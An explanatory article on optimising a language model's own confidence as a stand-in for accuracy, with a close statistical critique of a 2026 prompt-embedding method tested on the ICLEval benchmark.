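# A language model's own confidence as an optimisation target: when it raises accuracy and when it only fits the output format

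## What does it mean to optimise a model's own confidence?

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Anyone with access to these probabilities can use the ones assigned to the model's answer as a measure of its confidence, without an answer key or a second model to grade the answer.

Researchers first used confidence measures to decide which answers to trust. More recently, they have begun to optimise these measures by adjusting the prompt or the model itself to raise confidence, in the hope that accuracy rises too. A *confidence proxy* is a number that they compute from the model's own probabilities and optimise in place of accuracy. Whether it is a good substitute depends on exactly what it measures.

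### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The software then takes the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

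Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens get any probability: Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is −0.51 for Canberra, −1.20 for Sydney and −2.30 for Melbourne. It is zero when the probability is one and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which logarithms conveniently turn into a sum. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so researchers often average the log-probability per token. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36, but averaging the log-probabilities and converting back gives a length-adjusted probability of 0.6.

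Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of one token. It is the average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, each weighted by the token's probability: H = −Σ p ln p. In the example this gives 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. Low entropy means a concentrated distribution. The entropy would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three tokens shared it equally.

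Swapping the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra, so that the wrong city has 0.6 and the right one 0.3, leaves the entropy at 0.90 but lowers the log-probability of the right answer from −0.51 to −1.20. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is right, but computing the log-probability of the right answer requires knowing that answer.

### Given answers and the model's own answers

*Confidence in given answers* is the probability that the model assigns to answers supplied with the prompt and assumed to be correct. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) use this kind of confidence in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, where each prompt contains demonstrations (worked input-output examples) followed by a new question. They compute a proxy from the log-probabilities of the demonstrated outputs and raise it by making small changes to the prompt's numerical representation. They chose not to use entropy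 because it ignores the labels and risks collapsing onto incorrect tokens.

The method needs the demonstrated answers to be right, which Saglam and Kalogerias list among its limitations. The proxy also covers only a few examples, between 3 and 31 per prompt in their tests. An optimiser can push the proxy close to its maximum on those examples without improving the answer to the next question, as can happen with any training loss.

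A model's *confidence in its own answers* is how concentrated or consistent its outputs are, and entropy is one measure of it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) divide the measures used as training rewards into two kinds. Certainty-based measures use the probabilities along a single response, while ensemble-based measures sample several responses and reward agreement among them. Neither kind uses a correct answer, so neither penalises a confident mistake. The researchers conclude that training on any of these measures produces sharpening, meaning that probability moves towards answers the model already favours. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives one city a probability of 0.6, sharpening moves that probability towards 1, whether the city is Canberra or Sydney.

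Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user provides it. A confidence reading taken in one of these settings may therefore not carry over to the other.

Both kinds also differ from *stated confidence*, the number a model writes when a user asks how sure it is. "I am 80% sure" is generated text, and the 80% may not match the model's underlying probabilities. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Much of the recent evidence concerns stated confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about confidence proxies.

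### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments for optimising confidence tend to treat three claims as one. The prediction claim is that confident answers are more often right. The selection claim is that picking the most confident of several answers to the same question helps. The optimisation claim is that increasing a model's confidence makes it more accurate. The first two involve comparing outputs of an unchanged model, but optimisation changes the model or its prompt, and a correlation observed beforehand does not settle what that change will do.

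Consider two questions, each with two possible answers, and let confidence be the probability of whichever answer the model favours.

| | Confidence before | Probability of the right answer before | Confidence after | Probability of the right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Question B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Before optimisation, confidence perfectly predicts which answer is correct, since the model is more confident on question A, which it gets right, than on question B, which it gets wrong. Sharpening then raises average confidence from 0.70 to 0.99. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it scores one out of two both before and after sharpening. If the software samples answers according to their probabilities, the expected share of correct answers falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Confidence is now the same on both questions,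 so it no longer predicts which answer is correct.

The same procedure would have raised the sampled accuracy of a model that favoured the right answer on both questions, so the outcome depends on where the model starts. He et al. saw a similar pattern when they used a confidence reward to train a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's top answer was right. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

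Goodhart's law is the general form of the warning: once people make a measure their target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one sense in which a model's confidence can predict whether its answers are right. A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right, so answers with confidence 0.7 should be correct 70% of the time. The usual test, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

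*Discrimination* is how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On a task with a fixed set of allowed answers, it depends on whether the right answer gets more probability than the wrong ones. Researchers commonly score confidence over many answers with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

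Calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has no calibration error, yet its right and wrong answers have identical scores. They also found that training Qwen3-8B with rewards for both correct answers and calibrated stated confidence reduced its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. Conversely, adding the same amount to every confidence score can ruin calibration but does not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

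According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks after their initial training on text, but later tuning on instructions and human feedback makes their calibration worse, even where it improves accuracy.

### How well does confidence predict correctness before optimisation?

The answer depends heavily on how researchers obtain the confidence. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) gave ten openly available models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They asked each model to estimate its own accuracy on a question before answering, then compared this estimate with the probability the model gave the correct option. The average correlation was 0.04 (Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line), so stated confidence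 was almost useless for predicting this probability. The researchers then fine-tuned the models and attached a probe, a simple linear readout of a model's internal activations, to predict the same probability. On topics outside the training set, the correlation reached 0.73.

The jump reflects a change in measurement as well as training, since the "before" figure comes from a written statement and the "after" figure from a probe. It does not support the claim about optimisation, because training only improved predictions of the original model's accuracy. The fine-tuned copies could no longer answer questions at all.

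Yax and colleagues also compared the trained estimate with output consistency, which is one minus the ratio of the entropy over the answer options to its maximum. (In the Australian example this is 1 − 0.90/1.10, or 0.18, whichever city is most likely.) For one model on medical questions, the estimate correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, it correlated at 0.84 with consistency and at 0.99 with accuracy. So when the questions were less like those in training, the estimate mostly reflected how concentrated the answers were. It was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be detectable from inside the model, which is a serious problem for any proxy that measures confidence in the model's own answers.

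Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, instead sampled 100 responses to each question and took the share that were correct. They then tested whether ranking the questions by confidence, again measured before the model answered, gave the same order as ranking them by this share. They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They compared stated confidence, a trained probe, and their version of P(True), which is the probability of "Yes" as against "No" when the prompt asks whether the model can answer the question. The table gives the lowest and highest rho over seven datasets of trivia, mathematics and exam questions.

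| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.02 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.25 to 0.72 | 0.02 to 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

Nearly all the values are positive, which gives the claim about prediction some support, but they vary widely. Stated confidence was the best measure on most datasets for gpt-oss-20b and a poor one for Qwen3-8B. P(True), the only one of the three that uses token probabilities directly, never exceeded 0.48. Several of the lowest figures come from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models answered only 2 to 4% of them correctly, which leaves few correct answers to rank.

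Studies differ on whether token probability or stated confidence is the better measure of a model's confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that, on a multiple-choice knowledge test, token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence in both English and African languages. In the African languages it was also better calibrated, with an error of 0.429 against 0.561. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, where stated confidence had an AUROC 3.8 points higher.

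### From predicting to selecting

A confidence score can predict correctness well across questions and still not help choose between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. Every response to the easy question has a confidence score of 1, and every response to the hard question has a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, so the score doesn't help pick a response.

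In real models, too, confidence tends to track how hard a question is better than whether a particular response is right. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their best measure was the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. It ordered questions by difficulty with a score of 0.740 and separated right from wrong responses to the same question with a score of 0.615, where 0.5 is chance on both scales. For entropy, the scores were 0.664 and 0.532. Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Without them, the 0.740 falls to 0.666. Even so, an AUROC pooled over a whole benchmark is questionable evidence about how well a measure selects among responses to the same question, because 99% of the pairs of right and wrong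 responses in these data came from different questions.

A weak signal can still be useful. Giving more weight to responses that were confident near their end raised accuracy by one percentage point over a plain majority vote among 256 responses, with gains in four of the five models. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger average gain over majority voting, 5.4%, from weights based on how confidence changes during a response. The result also depends on the voting rule. If four responses that score 1 each give the same wrong answer and a single correct response scores 2, adding the scores makes the wrong answer win by 4 to 2, even though confidence ranked the correct response first.

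Zhou and colleagues also examined which tokens make a response look confident. Word-like tokens had an average entropy of 0.535 and tokens containing digits 0.047, with punctuation and mathematical symbols in between. Later fragments of a word scored as more certain than the first, presumably because the beginning of a word largely determines its ending. The average confidence of a response therefore depends partly on what kinds of token it contains. This adds noise when confidence is used to select responses, but when confidence is the target, an optimiser can raise it by changing the form of the text without changing the answer.

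## How can a prompt be tuned to raise confidence, and does accuracy follow?

Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the numbers that the model receives in place of a prompt's words. The wording stays the same, so their method cannot raise confidence by changing the form of the text. In their tests on three small models, average accuracy rose by three to seven percentage points, and accuracy did not fall on any task. On two copying tasks, the confidence proxy rose but accuracy did not change.

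A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. The experiment used three openly available models, Llama 3.1-8B (4,096 numbers per embedding), Qwen3-4B (2,560) and Gemma 2-2B. Normally a model looks up each embedding in a fixed table, so a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. The optimiser instead shifts the embedding at each position separately, to values that need not match any token in the vocabulary. The text of the demonstrations stays the same, and only its embeddings change slightly.

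The same two researchers had already used this kind of search in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) to make a model's continuations less toxic. They adjusted prompt embeddings and measured toxicity with a separate scoring system. The later method relies on the model's confidence in the demonstrated answers instead of an outside scorer.

### What the proxy measures

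The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, without generating anything. This gives the probability of each token in each demonstrated answer, given the text before it. The proxy combines three quantities computed from these probabilities.

The main quantity in the proxy is mean confidence, C, which is the average of each demonstrated answer's length-adjusted probability, c. C can be high even when a few tokens have very low probability, so the proxy also includes R, the probability below which the lowest tenth of all the answer tokens fall. The last quantity, G, is the average rise in c from one demonstration to the next, with any fall counted as zero. The reasoning is that a model that is learning the task should predict later answers more easily than earlier ones.

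The proxy is a weighted sum of the three:

f = 0.6C + 0.3R + 0.1G

Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations, each with a two-token answer.

| Demonstration | Token probabilities | Length-adjusted probability c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 |

Mean confidence C is 0.60. The usual quantile interpolation puts R at 0.36, halfway between the two lowest of the six token probabilities, 0.32 and 0.40. Confidence rises by 0.20 twice, so G is 0.20. The proxy is therefore 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.488.

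Now suppose the optimiser raises the weakest token's probability from 0.32 to 0.50. The first answer's c becomes 0.50, C rises to 0.633 and R to 0.45, but G falls to 0.15 because the later answers now improve less on the first. The proxy becomes 0.530, with R adding 0.027, C adding 0.020 and G subtracting 0.005. Saglam and Kalogerias gave G a small weight because it pulls early and late demonstrations in opposite directions. G also prevents the proxy from reaching 1 with these weights. If every token had a probability of 1, G would be 0 and f would be 0.9.

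This measure has a weakness at the first demonstration. No earlier example shows the task, so the probability of the first answer is weak evidence of whether the model has inferred the rule. The optimiser can still raise that probability by adjusting the embeddings before the answer, and most of the gain counts towards the proxy.

### How the search raises it

To increase f, the optimiser needs the gradient, the direction in which changing the embeddings raises f fastest. The standard way to compute it is to work backwards through the network. Saglam and Kalogerias thought this would take too much computation to do for every question, and the quantile also makes the proxy uneven in places. They instead estimate the gradient by trial and error, using only ordinary forward passes.

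At each step, the method generates N random perturbations, U₁ to U_N, each the same shape as the embeddings X. It adds a small multiple μ of each one to the embeddings, recomputes the proxy, and combines the results:

ĝ = (1/N) Σ [(f(X + μUᵢ) − f(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

For example, if μ is 0.004 and a perturbation raises the proxy from 0.488 to 0.490, its weight in the sum is the slope in that direction, 0.002/0.004 = 0.5. A perturbation that lowers the proxy to 0.487 has a weight of −0.25. The embeddings then move a short distance along the estimated gradient, and the process repeats from there.

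These estimates are noisy because the method samples only eight random directions per step (16 for Llama), while the average prompt has 588 tokens, or about 1.5 million adjustable numbers for Qwen. The method therefore limits the size of each step by capping the gradient at every token position.

The optimiser adjusts only the demonstrations. In these models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the question at the end doesn't affect the probabilities of the demonstrated answers. Perturbing the question would add noise without changing the proxy. Changes to the demonstrations do affect the model's answer, since the question comes after them.

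Three further rules control the search:

- If the proxy starts below 0.05, the method skips optimisation and uses the original prompt. Near zero, the proxy is so flat that small perturbations reveal almost nothing about which way to go.
- If the cosine similarity between the new and original embeddings drops below 0.2, the method moves the new ones back to that limit. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.
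- The search stops after five steps in a row without improvement in the proxy, or after 250 steps in total.

A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the second rule lets the embeddings move a long way. Saglam and Kalogerias credit these safeguards with preventing any loss of accuracy, but a limit this loose seems unlikely to prevent much loss by itself.

The method returns the embeddings with the highest proxy value found at any step, and the model answers the question from those. The starting embeddings are among the candidates, so the final proxy value cannot be lower than the initial one. A proxy gain therefore shows only that the search found embeddings that score higher on the proxy. The procedure does not check the gain against a demonstration held back from the optimisation.

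This takes far more computation than just asking the question. Qwen needed about 60 steps per question on average, each with nine forward passes, or around 540 passes in total. Llama needed about 810 passes and Gemma about 310. Average running times ranged from roughly 10 to 60 seconds per question, depending on the task.

### The benchmark

Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method on *ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures how well models learn from examples in a prompt. On most tests, a model can fail because it lacks knowledge or because it didn't learn from the examples, and the score doesn't show which. ICLEval reduces this problem by using tasks that need little outside knowledge.

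It has 2,040 questions in 12 tasks. Two tasks, with 290 questions, test exact copying. In String Completion, a random 16-character string replaces a name throughout a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to complete the string's last appearance from its first eight characters. In Dictionary Search, the model has to find the value for a given key in a list of key-value pairs.

The other ten tasks test rule learning, using ordinary words, sentences, number lists and invented records. In Order Adjustment, for example, the model must rearrange items as shown in the demonstrations, and in De-Duplication it must find or remove repeated items. In Relation Analysis, it is given pairs of friends and must list all the friends of one person. List Mapping has 250 different rules for turning one list of numbers into another, some of them hard even for people.

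Three tasks have a fixed set of allowed answers. Order Check and Duplication Check allow True or False, and Format Check allows six data format names. The remaining tasks, which contain about three quarters of the questions, require free-form answers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) divides the same questions into 17 tasks because it treats some variants separately, and it averages over questions instead of tasks. The choice of average makes little difference to the results here.

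### Did accuracy rise?

The table gives the share of correct answers before and after optimisation, with the smallest model first.

| Task | Questions | Gemma 2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String Completion | 100 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Dictionary Search | 190 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Format Check | 120 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.07 → 0.17 |
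| Format Cloning | 100 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Format Conversion | 120 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.88 |
| Order Check | 100 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Order Adjustment | 240 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.95 |
| Duplication Check | 300 | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| De-Duplication | 300 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
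| Count & Navigation | 120 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.34 |
| Relation Analysis | 100 | 0.03 → 0.12 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| List Mapping | 250 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Mean over tasks | | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.71 |

Accuracy rose in 24 of the 36 combinations of task and model and stayed the same in the other 12. The gains on De-Duplication and Order Adjustment are the most convincing, because these tasks have hundreds of questions and free-form answers that a model is unlikely to get right by guessing. On De-Duplication, Qwen's correct answers rose from about 211 to about 254 out of 300.

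Some of the largest relative gains are less impressive than they look. Llama's accuracy on Format Check more than doubled, but only to 0.17, the level expected from random guessing among six labels. Chen and colleagues found that many models do worse than chance on this task because they answer "JSON", which is not one of the labels. They also found a much simpler remedy in adding demonstrations, which raised the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA2-7B, from 0.017 with 6 demonstrations to 0.983 with 12 on one version of the task.

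Llama 3.1-8B's starting scores were also unusually low on two tasks, Format Check and Count & Navigation. Chen and colleagues measured 0.30 and 0.52 on these tasks for the closely related Llama 3-8B without any tuning, and Llama 3.1-8B remained below both figures even after optimisation. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the gap to differences between the two models, but differences in how the two teams ran the tests could also explain it.

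To check whether the overall gains could be due to chance, they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. They report p-values of 0.001 for Llama, 0.038 for Qwen and less than 0.001 for Gemma. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if optimisation made no real difference.)

The p-value of 0.038 reported for Qwen does not fit the table. Qwen's accuracies imply 140 more correct answers after optimisation than before, compared with roughly 114 for Llama and 58 for Gemma. For a given net gain, McNemar's test gives a weaker result the more answers switch between right and wrong. But even if all 2,040 of Qwen's answers had switched, p would be about 0.001. A p-value of 0.038 would require about 6,200 switches, three times the number of questions. Either the p-value or the table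 must be wrong, and no corrected version of the paper had appeared by early December 2026. If the table is right, the evidence that Qwen improved is stronger than the reported p-value suggests.

A more serious concern is that the absence of losses in the main table may hold only for well-chosen settings. Saglam and Kalogerias selected the step size and perturbation size for each model using about 7% of the questions, and their final results cover the whole benchmark. When they used 32 perturbations per step for Qwen instead of the chosen eight, accuracy was 0.36 lower on Format Check and 0.22 higher on Format Cloning. More perturbations give a more precise estimate of the gradient, so such a large drop would be surprising if a higher proxy reliably meant better answers.

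### Comparison with other methods

Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method with three others that also leave the model unchanged. Contextual Calibration estimates a model's bias towards particular labels by giving it inputs with no content, then corrects for that bias. DC-PMI adjusts each label's probability for how likely the label would be in that kind of prompt anyway. The third method, which they call DEmO, addresses how a model's answers can depend on the order of the demonstrations. All three need a fixed set of labels, so the comparison covers at most the three classification tasks.

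On Llama and Qwen, embedding optimisation matched or beat all three, though often by small margins. Every method scored the same on Order Check, where there was almost no room to improve. On Duplication Check, embedding optimisation beat the best alternative by 0.76 to 0.70 on Llama and by 0.75 to 0.73 on Qwen. Its clearest win was on Format Check with Qwen, by 0.36 to DEmO's 0.17.

On Gemma, DEmO did better than embedding optimisation on all three tasks, scoring 0.85 against 0.07 on Format Check. The starting proxy, Gemma's confidence in the demonstrated answers, was below 0.05 on every Format Check question, so embedding optimisation never began its search and had no effect. Gemma could evidently do the task when given the demonstrations differently, so its low confidence was a poor guide to its ability.

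It is not entirely clear which method achieved the 0.85, because Saglam and Kalogerias describe DEmO in two ways. In one place, they say it processes each demonstration separately and combines the effects on the label probabilities. That description fits *Batch-ICL* (2024), which processes demonstrations separately so that their order doesn't matter. Elsewhere, they describe DEmO as a way of scoring different orders.

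The comparison also leaves out other methods that tune a prompt's numerical representation. One of them, *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025), starts from the demonstrations and outperforms ordinary prompt tuning even when both adjust the same number of parameters, which supports the idea that demonstrations are a good starting point. Without a direct comparison with these methods, it is hard to say how much of the gain on ICLEval comes from this confidence proxy.

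### Which parts of the method matter?

Using Qwen, Saglam and Kalogerias removed each part of the proxy in turn and rescaled the weights of the remaining parts. Mean confidence mattered most. Without it, the share of prompts that improved during optimisation fell from over 90% to about half, and the average proxy gain shrank by about 40%. Removing the quantile also reduced the proxy gains, while removing the improvement term helped very slightly.

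These results measure how well the search raises the proxy. They don't show which part of the proxy makes answers more accurate, and a part could be easy to optimise without contributing to accuracy. In another test, the optimiser perturbed the question as well as the demonstrations, and accuracy fell on the tasks where this changed the course of the search. This supports the decision not to perturb the question.

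A useful control would have been to move the embeddings by the same distance in random directions. On a task such as Format Check, where a strong tendency to answer "JSON" lowers accuracy, almost any disturbance might help by weakening that tendency. If random changes produced similar gains, the disturbance would explain the improvement, rather than the higher confidence.

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the pattern of gains to *latent capability*, meaning that optimisation helps when a model can already do a task but isn't fully using that ability. They point to Gemma, which started at 0.03 on both Relation Analysis and Count & Navigation but improved only on the first. The explanation is plausible, but they identify latent capability mainly by whether accuracy improved, so it cannot be used to predict where the method will work. Gemma's result on Format Check also contradicts any simple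 version of the explanation, because Gemma had the ability and the method did not bring it out.

They also note that some of the longest searches, such as Qwen's 81 steps on Format Check and Gemma's 71 on Relation Analysis, produced some of the largest gains. But Qwen also averaged 70 steps on Duplication Check, where accuracy rose by only 0.02, and 53 on String Completion, where it did not rise.

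### Why copying did not improve

On String Completion and Dictionary Search, the optimiser raised the proxy, but accuracy did not change for any of the three models. The answers are mostly long strings or whole sentences, so a small label space cannot explain this. Nor can a lack of room for improvement, since Llama got only 57% of the String Completion questions right and Gemma got 66% on Dictionary Search.

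Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that greater confidence in the example sequences doesn't help a model reproduce one specific string, and the design of Dictionary Search helps explain why. In one version, each key is a random string and each value an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, so nothing in the prompt lets the model predict a sentence when it first appears in the list. The proxy rewards making these sentences more probable, but the question tests whether the model can go back and find the right one.

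Chen and colleagues traced many String Completion errors to a further obstacle, the way models divide text into tokens. A 16-character string may split into different tokens when it appears whole than when it appears as two halves, so the model cannot just repeat the tokens it saw earlier. Adjusting the embeddings of the earlier text does not remove this mismatch, however confident the model becomes.

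## Do larger confidence gains go with larger accuracy gains?

On Qwen, the optimiser raised both confidence and accuracy on De-Duplication, but only confidence on String Completion. An overall rise in accuracy therefore does not show that higher confidence caused it. Saglam and Kalogerias tested whether tasks with larger confidence gains also had larger accuracy gains. They found this pattern for Llama and Gemma, but for Qwen only after leaving out two of the 12 tasks. The results give some support for using confidence as a proxy for accuracy, but less than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the proxy a reliable signal.

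### How the test works

For each model, every task gives one point made up of two numbers. The proxy gain is the average rise in the confidence proxy over the task's questions, and the accuracy gain is the change in the share of correct answers. Saglam and Kalogerias ranked the 12 tasks by each number and calculated Spearman's rho, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no two tasks tie, there is a shortcut:

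ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. Tied tasks each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. The table shows an invented example with five tasks. Two of them have no accuracy gain, so each gets an accuracy rank of 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

| Task | Proxy gain | Rank | Accuracy gain | Rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
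| A | 0.02 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.03 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0.08 | 3 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.12 | 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 3.5, so the shortcut gives 1 − 21/120 = 0.825. The tie makes this slightly wrong, and correlating the ranks directly gives 0.821.

The p-value for rho is calculated as if the two rankings were unrelated. The test is one-sided, so only positive correlations count as evidence, which is reasonable because the hypothesis predicts the direction. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* lists the values that rho must reach for a p-value of 5% or less in this test. The cut-off is 0.503 for 12 tasks and 0.564 for 10. For five tasks it is 0.9, so even the strong correlation in the example would not be significant.

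With 12 tasks, the shortcut becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/286, so a single task whose two ranks differ by 8 adds 64 to the sum and lowers ρ by 0.22. Duplication Check may have lowered Qwen's ρ by this much. Its accuracy gain of 0.02 was the fourth smallest, above three tasks with no gain. If its proxy gain was the largest of the 12, its ranks were 4 and 12.

### Working back from the combined result

Saglam and Kalogerias report that the correlation was significant for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. They then combined the three p-values by Fisher's method and got a chi-squared value of 13.95 and a combined p-value of 0.03, with all 12 tasks included. They do not give the rho or the p-value for each model, but Fisher's formula narrows them down:

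X² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃)

If all three true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, X² would follow a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, two for each test. X² is 13.95, so the three logarithms add up to −6.975 and the three p-values multiply to about 0.00093.

If Llama's and Gemma's p-values are both 0.05 or less, their product is at most 0.0025, so Qwen's must be at least 0.00093/0.0025, or about 0.37. Qwen's p-value also cannot exceed 1, so the product of the other two is at least 0.00093, and neither can be below about 0.019. The last column of the table converts these limits into approximate values of rho.

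| Model | One-sided p-value | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.019 to 0.05 | about 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.019 to 0.05 | about 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 or more | about 0.10 or less |

Llama and Gemma passed the threshold narrowly. With a rho of 0.6, a task's rank on proxy gain accounts for about 36% of the variance in its rank on accuracy gain, compared with 25% for a rho of 0.5. For Qwen, the proxy gains barely predicted where accuracy would improve.

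### Are the three models separate pieces of evidence?

Fisher's method tests the hypothesis that none of the three models has a correlation. Rejecting it means that at least one probably does, which the separate results for Llama and Gemma had already suggested, so the rejection does not show that the proxy works for Qwen.

Fisher's method also assumes that the tests are independent, but these three models answered the same questions on the same 12 tasks. If some feature of a task, such as the length of its answers, happened to produce large gains in both confidence and accuracy, it could do so in all three models. Fisher's method would then count one coincidence as three independent results, and the combined p-value would be too small.

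The same problem arises in biology. In *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data*, several cancer datasets shared the same healthy-tissue data, which made their p-values correlated and inflated Fisher's statistic. The paper corrected for this with a version of Brown's method, which rescales the statistic according to how strongly the tests are correlated.

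The published accuracies give some idea of how much this matters. Llama and Qwen improved on much the same tasks, and the rank correlation between their accuracy gains is about 0.89. Gemma's accuracy gains correlate at only about 0.1 with those of either model. The correlation between the models' proxy gains is unknown, which makes the combined result borderline. Brown's method would raise the combined p-value from 0.03 to about 0.05 if that correlation were 0.5 for each pair, and to just over 0.06 if all three models had the same order of proxy gains.

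### Leaving out two tasks

Qwen's correlation became significant when Saglam and Kalogerias excluded the tasks Order Check and Duplication Check. The cut-offs imply that rho rose from about 0.10 or less with 12 tasks to roughly 0.56 or more with 10.

The paper excludes Order Check because Qwen already answered every question correctly, so accuracy could not rise. On Duplication Check, the proxy rose a lot but accuracy hardly rose, which the paper attributes to the task having only two possible answers. Both explanations are plausible, but they were offered after the results were known, and they concern the two tasks that had weakened the correlation.

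Whether tasks are excluded before or after seeing the results matters because there are 66 ways to drop two tasks from 12. Someone who looks at a plot and removes the two most awkward points has in effect searched through many of these combinations, so a 5% significance threshold no longer means a 5% risk of a false positive. *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a guide to the test from the Python library SciPy, advises choosing the threshold before analysing the data. The tasks to include should also be chosen before the analysis.

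Researchers can sometimes justify an exclusion afterwards if the reason has nothing to do with the result. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match handwritten answers to their writers' ages. Lee later removed 18 of the 3,243 scored responses, regardless of whether they were correct, because a known technical fault had duplicated the models' output within a session.

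A rule of this kind could cover Order Check. For example, researchers could decide in advance to exclude any task on which a model starts with an accuracy above 0.95. This would remove Order Check for Qwen, but they would have to apply the rule to every model, so it would also remove Order Check and Format Cloning for Llama, which started at 0.98 and 0.97 on those tasks. Saglam and Kalogerias describe exclusions only for Qwen.

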